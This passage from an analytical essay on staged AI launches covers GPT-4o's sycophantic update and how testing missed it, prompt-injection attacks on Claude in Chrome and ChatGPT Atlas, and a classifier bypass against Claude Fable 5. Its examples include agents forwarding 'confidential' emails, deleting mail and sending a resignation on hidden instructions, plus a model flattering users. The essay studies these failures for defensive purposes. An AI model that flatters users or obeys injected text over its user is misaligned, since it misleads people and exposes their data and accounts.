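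The ratings were also a poor check because OpenAI had used the same kind of data in training. A model rewarded for earning thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them in a test, whether or not its answers have improved. A good result could therefore show that the training had worked as designed even if the design was wrong.

Testing with more users would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion that the new version was ready to launch. Suppose that people preferred its answer in 52% of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, OpenAI could not have ruled out chance, but with 100,000 it could have been practically certain, and correct, that users preferred the new version.

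The right measurement might have needed only a few hundred conversations. Suppose that when someone describes a bad plan and asks for an opinion, the old version endorses it 10% of the time and the new one 20%. About 200 of these conversations from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. OpenAI hasn't said how many users were in its test, but even 0.01% of its weekly users would be 50,000 people. The difficult part is judging whether each answer was too agreeable, which needs human reviewers or a grading model that doesn't share the fault.

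A short test also misses slow effects. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later, but that regret may never appear in the data.

### What OpenAI promised

The first explanation, published on 29 April, promised changes to training, more evaluations and more chances for users to test models before release. It did not mention testers' doubts. Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, he welcomed the second explanation, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good account of a technical outage.

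In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions or indirect measurements could justify blocking it even when an A/B test looked good. This is the most important promise because the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update if OpenAI had followed it then. The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, would improve its A/B tests, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

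OpenAI also proposed an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch and comment directly. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which gives OpenAI more detail than a thumbs-down rating. But people who sign up to criticise a chatbot are probably not the people most likely to be harmed by its flattery. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

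Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements about sycophancy with what it had done so far. Outsiders can check only some of the promises. They can read OpenAI's release notes and any sycophancy scores it publishes. The promise to block launches is much harder to check, because outsiders can't see when OpenAI quietly drops an update, and an update released despite a tester's doubts looks like any other. The public learned of testers' doubts about the April update only because the update failed and OpenAI chose to describe them. To show that it had kept this promise, a company could publish the number of updates it had delayed or abandoned because of testers' concerns.

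### Too little exposure, or too little measurement

A limited launch can miss a fault because the fault never occurs during it, or because it occurs and nobody measures it. Bing's five-turn limit is an example of the first, because while it applied no conversation could reach 15 turns, however many people used Bing. The Indian test and GPT-4o's live comparison are examples of the second. The complaints suggest that Sydney was already insulting people in November 2022, and the users in OpenAI's test almost certainly received flattering answers, since they had the update that everyone else got later.

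Once a laboratory knows what a fault looks like, it can usually search the stored conversations from the limited stage to find out whether the fault occurred there. If it did not, the next launch needs more users, more time or fewer restrictions on what users can do. If it did, the next launch needs better measurement, since a larger sample would mainly expose more people to harm. When a fault occurred but was missed, the chance *d* of detecting each case, in the earlier formula for the wait until a first detection, was close to zero, so no realistic number of sessions would have been enough.

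A fault that nobody has thought of is harder to measure. Laboratories can partly address this by having people read complete conversations from the limited stage, without a checklist, and compare them with conversations from the previous version. They can also make sure that complaints reach someone who knows the product. Even a vague worry can be worth a delay. OpenAI's testers noticed that something had changed but couldn't name the fault, and spending a week finding out what they meant would have done OpenAI little harm.

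A wide release eventually exposes faults that the laboratory's measurements missed, because enough unhappy users will complain. This is roughly what happened with GPT-4o over the weekend of 26 April. A longer stage between the small A/B test and the full rollout, as in a canary release, might therefore have helped even without a sycophancy test. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users for four days, the update would have reached about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million, and some of them would probably have complained just as loudly.

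## Claude for Chrome: a browser agent tested on a limited group

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 customers a browser extension called Claude for Chrome, which it later renamed Claude in Chrome. The extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Anthropic started small partly because it hoped real browsing would reveal attack patterns missing from its own tests. Early use has almost exactly this purpose in the safety argument for a capped launch.

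### Attackers who need no account

A browser agent is vulnerable to prompt injection because the model reads the user's request and web pages together. Nolan (2025) explains in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that AI browsers can fail to distinguish a trusted user's instructions from text on an untrusted page. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests, and one of the emails contains instructions in white text that Claude can read but the user can't see. If Claude obeys, it forwards every email containing the word "confidential" to the attacker before writing the replies.

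Browsing makes this worse because the agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including adverts and shared documents, and can act on what it reads using accounts the user has already logged in to.

The attacker in this example never uses Claude and needs only a website or an email account. Vetting users therefore doesn't keep such attackers out, and a cap on users limits only the number of possible victims.

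### The test results at launch

Anthropic explains in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that internal testing can't reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make or the way malicious content appears in practice. It planned to use findings from the pilot to improve its classifiers, train its models and design better permission controls.

Anthropic had already run its own red-teaming, with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new defences, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the security team wanted messages deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The new defences included clearer standing instructions about sensitive data, a ban on certain types of website, and early classifiers for suspicious instructions. With them, the overall success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific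 to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, it fell from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic ran these tests in an autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for confirmation less often. Users who kept the normal settings had to approve risky actions such as purchases, so they had some extra protection if they read the requests carefully.

Willison (2025) had written two days earlier that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but considered 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate.

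His reaction is easier to understand if we consider a user who meets several pages that carry an attack on the agent. If each attack has an independent 11.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51% after six such pages and 70% after ten. Most pages carry no attack, but an attacker can send one person ten emails at almost no cost.

Assuming that attempts are independent probably overstates the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for the model, which Anthropic released that November. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. Attacks seem to succeed quickly in some situations and to fail in others almost regardless of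 how often they are repeated.

### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic widened access in the following steps. The last date comes from its blog, and the others come from its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Examples of new functions |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
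| 29 September 2025 | Everyone else on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | Repeating a workflow that the user has recorded |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | Automatic approval of actions that Claude judges safe |

The first stage lasted only three weeks. Anthropic had said it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely, but it set no figure. It published new rates in November, when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then it had already admitted the whole waiting list, and outsiders had no measurements to judge those earlier steps by.

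Anthropic also added functions each time it added users, so experience from one stage was only partly relevant to the next. For example, the first 1,000 users could not schedule tasks to run while they were away, so their use could not show how attacks on unattended tasks would go. The general release in August 2026 added no new subscription plans and affected risk mainly by letting Claude do more without asking for permission.

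### Lower attack rates and stronger attacks

For the November figures, Anthropic used an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining known techniques. The table shows the success rate of the attacks that reached each model.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the pilot's launch | Safeguards in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
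| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards clearly improved during the three months of limited access, since the attack success rate for Sonnet 4 fell by about four-fifths with no change of model. The original safeguards also look weaker here than in August, when they roughly halved the success rate in Anthropic's first test. Against this attacker, they stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

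The November safeguards also did worse on a harder test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of attacks from professional red-teamers succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November, compared with 1.4% in the earlier test. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic had also changed how it graded the results and let the model reason before acting, but stronger attacks probably explain much of the difference. A low attack success rate mostly shows how well a system resists the attacks in the test.

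Newer models resisted attacks much better. On the first test, which Anthropic has retired, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Claude Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. On the harder test, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. With safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic considers low-severity.

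One of the new safeguards, a classifier that checks each action Claude is about to take against what the user asked for, may help against attacks that nobody has seen before. If the user wanted a summary and Claude is about to send an email, the classifier can block the email without recognising the attack that caused it. Anthropic also trains probes to recognise hostile instructions in a page, but these depend on earlier examples. The classifier would be less useful against an attack that stays within the task, such as a page that persuades a shopping agent to choose a worse product.

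The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios in its system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rule of three makes this result compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for attacks of the same kinds. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns users that the risk "is not zero" and that novel attacks may emerge.

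### What Anthropic learned from pilot users

None of Anthropic's announcements of the pilot, the wider beta or the general release describes an attack first seen among pilot users. The company's "mailbox hygiene" example came from red-teaming before the pilot began. By August 2026 Anthropic was training Claude on a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and "real-world monitoring", but it did not say how many came from each source.

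The pilot may have revealed no new attacks, or Anthropic may have found some and kept the details private. I take its silence as weak evidence that it found none, because it said at launch that it wanted to share what it learned with other developers of browser agents. It could have reported how many attacks it detected, and how many used a new method, without explaining how any of them worked.

The pilot may have taught Anthropic more about ordinary use. A classifier has to distinguish hostile instructions from harmless ones, such as "click here to confirm", which are common in real browsing. Anthropic had also promised to base its permission controls on how people wanted to work. It later let users approve a whole plan at once and replaced its block on financial sites with a request for permission. These changes fit that promise, but Anthropic does not attribute them to the pilot.

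Outside researchers published new attacks on the extension after access had widened. The security firm Koi Security found a flaw, which it named ShadowPrompt, that let a web page take control of Claude without the user clicking anything. Root.cz's *ShadowPrompt* reports that Koi told Anthropic about the flaw on 26 December 2025, eight days after the extension opened to all paid plans. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports that Anthropic patched it. The timing suggests wider access attracted more scrutiny, although the researchers may have started earlier.

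Another security firm, LayerX, reported a flaw on 27 April 2026 that let other browser extensions give Claude instructions. According to Shrivastava, in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally. In May, Anthropic restricted outside requests to a fixed list of tasks. But The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) confirmed that another extension could still trigger some of those tasks in mid-July. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read any email.

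In both cases the extension accepted commands from the wrong source. Tests of whether Claude obeys hostile text on a page would probably not have found either flaw, however many pages they included.

### Atlas opened to far more people

OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser with ChatGPT built in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), it launched worldwide on 21 October 2025 for anyone with a Mac and a free or paid personal ChatGPT account. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT takes actions in the browser, launched in preview the same day for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. OpenAI announced no limit on how many of those subscribers could use it.

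Instead, OpenAI limited what the agent could do. It could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other applications. Users could run it without giving it access to their logged-in accounts, and it was supposed to pause on sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching. Willison (2025) reports in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that he tested this pause on GitHub and a banking site the day after launch, and it did not seem to activate on either.

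Outsiders found weaknesses almost immediately. On launch day, a researcher hid an instruction in a Google document and got ChatGPT to write "Trust No AI" instead of a summary. Futurism reports that journalists at The Register reproduced the trick. Nolan describes how, within two days, another user showed that a web page could get the agent to replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link. By the end of the week, the security firm NeuralTrust had disguised instructions as a web address. When the address was pasted into Atlas's address bar, the browser treated the instructions as a trusted command from the user, according to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025).

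These were demonstrations by people who wanted to publicise a weakness, and the first did no harm. They are not evidence that criminals were attacking Atlas users. They gave OpenAI specific faults to fix within days, but also exposed every user to anyone who copied the methods before OpenAI fixed them.

OpenAI's own search later found an attack that had gone unnoticed despite this attention. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after launch, describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a hostile instruction, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again. In one example, the attacker wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked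 for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI says the system found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, and the company updated the agent in response. This is good evidence that a laboratory can find some new attacks without waiting for users to encounter them, but it doesn't show that the system finds everything. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) reports that LayerX bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas.

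OpenAI scheduled Atlas to shut down on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT. OpenAI had withheld downloads from the Atlas agent at launch, but *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists them among the replacement's functions. The company says it is building on what it learned from Atlas but does not name any attack it learned about from users.

### Whether 1,000 users are worth attacking

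Criminals have little reason to attack a small pilot. Suppose that each of the 1,000 users had Claude read 50 pages a day, and that one page in a million contained an attack on browser agents. Together, the users would encounter one such page every 20 days. In the three weeks before Anthropic admitted more people, they would have encountered about one, so at an 11.2% success rate the chance of a successful attack would have been about 11%. At the same rates, a million users would encounter 50 such pages a day.

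Even this may overstate what a pilot can reveal, because attackers write more hostile pages when there are more agents to fool. If the number of hostile pages rose in proportion to the number of users, a group of 1,000 would meet them a million times less often than a group of a million, and in this example would wait about 55 years for the first one. The real wait should be much shorter, since some attacks work on several companies' agents and criminals may already be targeting a more popular one. But a new attack designed specifically for Claude is unlikely to appear while so few people use the extension, even if no attackers are deliberately waiting for the wide release.

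Anthropic's precautions reduced the chance further. The company asked for "trusted testers" without sensitive setups, advised them to start with sites they trusted, and blocked Claude from pirated content and other high-risk categories. These precautions were responsible while more than one attack in ten still worked, but they also kept the volunteers away from many of the pages where they were most likely to meet an attack.

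A laboratory could learn more from a group of this size by reserving some places for security researchers, paying them for new methods of attack, and letting them publish their findings after a fix. Most of the early findings about Atlas came from people who might well have accepted such an invitation. With the other volunteers' consent, the laboratory could also send them harmless test attacks during ordinary work, such as an email that tries to make Claude add a particular word to a reply. This would show how often the defences failed in everyday use, without having to wait for criminals to target a group of 1,000 people.

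## Claude Fable 5: restricted partners, general release, recall and a usage cap

Anthropic widened access to Claude for Chrome at every step, but its release of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 was less orderly. The company gave a related model to selected partners in April, then released Fable 5 to the public in June with strong safeguards. It withdrew Fable 5 three days later after a government directive and brought it back in July with a cap on subscribers' usage.

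| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
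| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, at up to 50% of subscribers' weekly allowance |
| 20 July | The 50% allowance becomes a standard part of the more expensive plans |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology classifier |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

### What the partners could test

Project Glasswing gives a few trusted organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company initially thought no existing safeguards were good enough for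 such a model, then released a public version less than three months later.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary. The restricted stage gave partners a chance to repair flaws in their software before the public got a similar model. Anthropic could also learn what skilled people achieved with few safeguards in their way. Knowing what an attacker would gain by defeating the public safeguards helps a laboratory decide how strong to make them.

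But the partners' work was a weak test of whether those safeguards would hold. Partners who wanted Mythos to look for a flaw could ask outright, so they had no reason to disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking steps. Their work also couldn't show how often Fable 5's classifiers would block legitimate requests. A year of trouble-free use by partners would have left both questions unanswered, just as months of CrowdStrike updates didn't expose a fault because none of them used the faulty input.

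### Red-teaming and the Amazon report

Anthropic relied on red-teaming for evidence about the safeguards. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's defences. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. It had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

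Thousands of hours is a lot for a red team but very little compared with public use. If 100,000 people had each used Fable 5 for six minutes on its first day, that would have come to 10,000 hours. Hardly any of them would have been attacking it, but together they would have asked for many kinds of help that a tester with a list of forbidden tasks might never think to test.

The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported was close to ordinary use of this kind. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers make such requests every day. Anthropic counts fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign in its list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block.

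A different partner stage might therefore have found the bypass before the launch. If engineers at Amazon, which was already in Glasswing, had spent a few weeks doing routine security work with the guarded model instead of the less guarded one, they could have reported the harmless requests it blocked and the doubtful ones it answered. Anthropic may not have had a guarded version ready in time, since it was still adding staff in the last month. Amazon may also have been one of the private organisations that did test the safeguards.

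A capped public launch that admitted security researchers would also have had a fair chance of revealing the bypass, because finding it did not take many users or much time. The government knew about it within three days.

### The directive and the dispute over the bypass

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

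The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and much of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that it had found and reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order.

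Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration were simple and already known. The company found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere.

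These tests are good evidence of what the Amazon researchers got from the model, but weaker evidence of what else the technique might make it reveal. When every model can find a flaw, getting Fable 5 to find it doesn't show whether the technique would also get Fable 5 to reveal the difficult flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testers could find out by using the technique on software that contains such flaws. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the tests it describes all use the easy examples from the report.

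The government's decision could be reasonable even if the bypass turned out to be trivial. On 12 June, officials had reason to think a safeguard on an exceptionally capable hacking model could fail, and they could not yet know how badly. If the failure extended to the difficult flaws, attackers could have used the model throughout the investigation. A suspension of a few weeks might seem a modest sacrifice to avoid that.

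Anthropic's best reply is that the same could be said of any model on the market. If all safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, a government that recalls a model whenever somebody finds one would, in the company's words, "essentially halt all new model deployments". This bypass shouldn't have changed anybody's estimate of the risk of worse ones much, because Anthropic had said in advance that narrow jailbreaks would turn up. A bypass that worked on one of the tasks Anthropic most wanted to block, such as writing ransomware, would have been much stronger evidence that the classifiers were failing.

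The suspension also went further than a concern about jailbreaks can easily justify. It cut off the Glasswing partners, who were vetted and already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so they would have gained little from bypassing Fable 5's classifiers.

### A fix after 19 days

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's figures. The classifier also wrongly flags more coding and debugging requests, which is hard to avoid because the attack looks so much like debugging. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

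When the new classifier blocked a request, the request went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Someone who tried the Amazon technique after the fix might therefore have got much the same answer from Opus 4.8. If the bypass really was minor, the classifier prevented very little harm and mainly helped get Fable 5 back online. The classifier would matter more if the technique also worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

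Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the government thought highly of safeguards whose failure had apparently led another part to restrict the model.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. That is only a rough guide to Anthropic's response lag, because the company spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with officials. In the earlier formula, a suspension reduces *c*, the fraction of full use, to zero, so no attacks succeed during the lag, however long it lasts. But legitimate users lose about as much use in 19 days without a model as in three weeks under a 10% cap, and a sudden suspension disrupts them more because they have already begun to rely on the model.

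If Fable 5 had still been at 10% of full use on 12 June, the government could have taken the milder step of asking Anthropic to stay at that level until it fixed the problem. The government might still have ordered a suspension, but Anthropic's complaint that it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people would have been weaker, and far fewer customers would have had to change their plans.

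### The 50% allowance

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July. After that, they would have to buy usage credits. Anthropic did not explain why it chose half. There is stronger evidence for a shortage of computing power, though the cap could also be read as a first-week precaution because it was introduced together with the repaired classifier.

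Under the original launch terms in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until the 22nd, then charge for it separately until it had enough capacity to make it a standard part of the plans again. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, also attributes this plan to concerns about computing capacity.

Anthropic eventually extended the July offer to the 19th. From the 20th, it included Fable 5 permanently in Max and premium Team plans, still at 50% of the weekly limit. Pro and standard Team subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for what they used. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that the company admitted demand had been hard to manage and said it was investing in more capacity.

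Willison and The Decoder both think Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its subscriptions because of competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder describes as similar in performance at a third of the cost. A cheaper rival is a good reason to change a commercial limit, but it is irrelevant to whether a laboratory has watched a new model for long enough.

The limit was also badly designed for catching attacks, if that was its purpose. It applied to subscriptions, but Anthropic announced no such limit for developers using Fable 5 through its API. The limit did not lead to wider access either. In November, the 50% allowance was still in force on the more expensive plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, and anyone who reached it could pay to continue. Subscribers on cheaper plans no longer had any included use.

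Whatever its purpose, the allowance may have reduced harm a little. In the running example, an uncapped launch leads to 53 successful attacks. Halving use would reduce that to about 28, and a 10% cap would reduce it to about eight. A weekly allowance would prevent fewer attacks than halving use, because it only affects people who would otherwise have spent more than half their limit on Fable 5, and an attacker who runs out can buy more use or open another account.

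Anthropic added no new limit for Fable 5.1 or 5.2. It says that neither model was part of the July promotion and that both follow the same standing rules as Fable 5, including the 50% allowance on the more expensive plans. After launching Fable 5.2, the company temporarily gave eligible subscribers extra Fable use. Unlike a usage cap, this encouraged heavier use when Anthropic had the least experience of how people might misuse the model.

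Fable 5.2 was off by default for enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. After seven days, Anthropic added it automatically for staff who already had another Fable model, unless the administrator had opted out. This delay may have slowed adoption at some large companies, but their employees were never the most likely attackers. None of these terms links a limit to monitoring for new attacks.

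### Broad safeguards that narrow after launch

Anthropic also staged the release by subject. It opened Fable 5 to everyone but at first blocked almost all biology questions, then gradually allowed more of them. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The initial block was like a usage cap of nearly zero that applied only to biology. This approach suits a model whose dangerous abilities are mostly in a few fields that a classifier can recognise.

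Recognising the field is much easier than recognising a harmful purpose within it. Scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom, and vaccine researchers often have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Somebody trying to make a weapon can describe the work in the same terms. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help such a person, so the company accepted that it would frustrate many legitimate users at first.

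A small launch with ordinary classifiers would have protected less well against this threat. Even at 1% of full use, the users admitted might include somebody who wanted to make a weapon, and a classifier that allowed most biology might miss a disguised request. To get past the broad classifier, that person would have had to disguise the request so well that it no longer looked like biology.

The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which let Fable 5 answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic wants to serve professional researchers in those fields through trusted access rather than loosen the classifier for everyone.

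The cyber classifiers follow a similar plan. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to refuse penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission, until the company can better restrict such work to people it trusts. Anthropic gave biology users more freedom over the summer, but the Amazon report led it to block more cyber requests.

Launching with a broad classifier is a very good way to find false positives. Each student's homework question it blocks gives Anthropic another example of what a narrower classifier should allow. The launch reveals much less about attacks, because a classifier that blocks nearly everything in a field also stops most attackers before they show how they would get past a more permissive one. Each narrowing is therefore in some ways a new launch, since finding no successful attacks under the broad classifier is weak evidence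 that the narrower one will stop them.

Before narrowing a classifier, a laboratory can test the new version on live traffic without letting it affect responses, as Anthropic did with its probe-based system in December 2025. Reviewers would then read the requests that the old classifier blocks and the new one would allow, because the change adds risk only for those.

If the old classifier blocks 100,000 biology requests a day, an 85% cut would release 85,000 of them. If reviewers read a random 300 of these and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 1% could still be harmful, or 850 a day. Reviewers would need to read about 25,500 and find nothing harmful to lower that limit to 10 a day. The laboratory could also give the narrower classifier to 1% of accounts at first. A clean sample of 300 would then put the limit at about nine harmful requests a day, and a mistake would do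 much less damage while reviewers kept reading.

### When a jailbreak should halt a rollout

After the dispute over the Amazon report, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings were most urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

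Reviewers set a jailbreak's level by adding up its scores on the four criteria described earlier, from the advantage it gives over existing tools to how easy it is to obtain. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level that reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if nobody can fix the weakness soon, if the weakness combines with another known one, or if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

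Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became widely known in December 2021, to show how the scale depends on existing tools. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the vulnerability then, before other tools could, would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale alone does not determine when a laboratory should stop widening access. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it confirms the severity. A laboratory could add its own rule for a capped launch. It might fix a CJS-1 finding without changing its plans, stay at the current cap for CJS-2 until a defence works, return to a smaller cap for CJS-3, and suspend access for CJS-4. Publishing the rule before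 the launch would let officials know what to expect and make it harder for the laboratory to make excuses later.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would be rated CJS-0, and the rollout would continue. That rating depends entirely on the finding that the technique added nothing to existing tools. Asking a model to fix code takes little skill, and other people could easily think of it, so the bypass would probably score high for ease of use and availability. If testers found that it gave even a small advantage over other models, those scores would count, and the rating could rise by more than one level.

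It is important to test a jailbreak on difficult targets before rating it, because responsible researchers often demonstrate a technique on something harmless, which can make it look weaker than it is. Until those tests are complete, a cautious laboratory could act on the highest rating that is still plausible. During a capped launch, that might mean staying at 5% of full use for another week, which affects few customers. Such caution is very disruptive once everybody has the model, which may be one reason the two sides disagreed so sharply in June.

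Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools also means that the same jailbreak gets a lower rating as rival laboratories release stronger models, even if it helps attackers as much as before. Each laboratory could then point to the others as proof that its own jailbreaks add nothing. The lower rating is partly justified, because blocking one model does little good if attackers can use another. But if several models gained the same dangerous ability in one month, every jailbreak for it might be rated CJS-0 even though the total danger had grown considerably.

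Developers also benefit from low ratings for their own models. The rule against lowering a score offers some protection, but a developer can still argue from the start that a jailbreak adds nothing. An outside body with access to the model could repeat the comparison on difficult targets, and its results would probably persuade a government more than the developer's own tests would.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

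On 30 November Anthropic announced several delays, and some news coverage conflated them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needs to slow down enough to proceed safely. He sets out principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, so the model would not have been available to users in November even without the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment with human values,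 and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay to training.

Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", according to Amodei, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Johnson gives the length of this pause as six weeks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats the pause in releases and the delay to training as separate decisions.

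Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to Tech Trenches.

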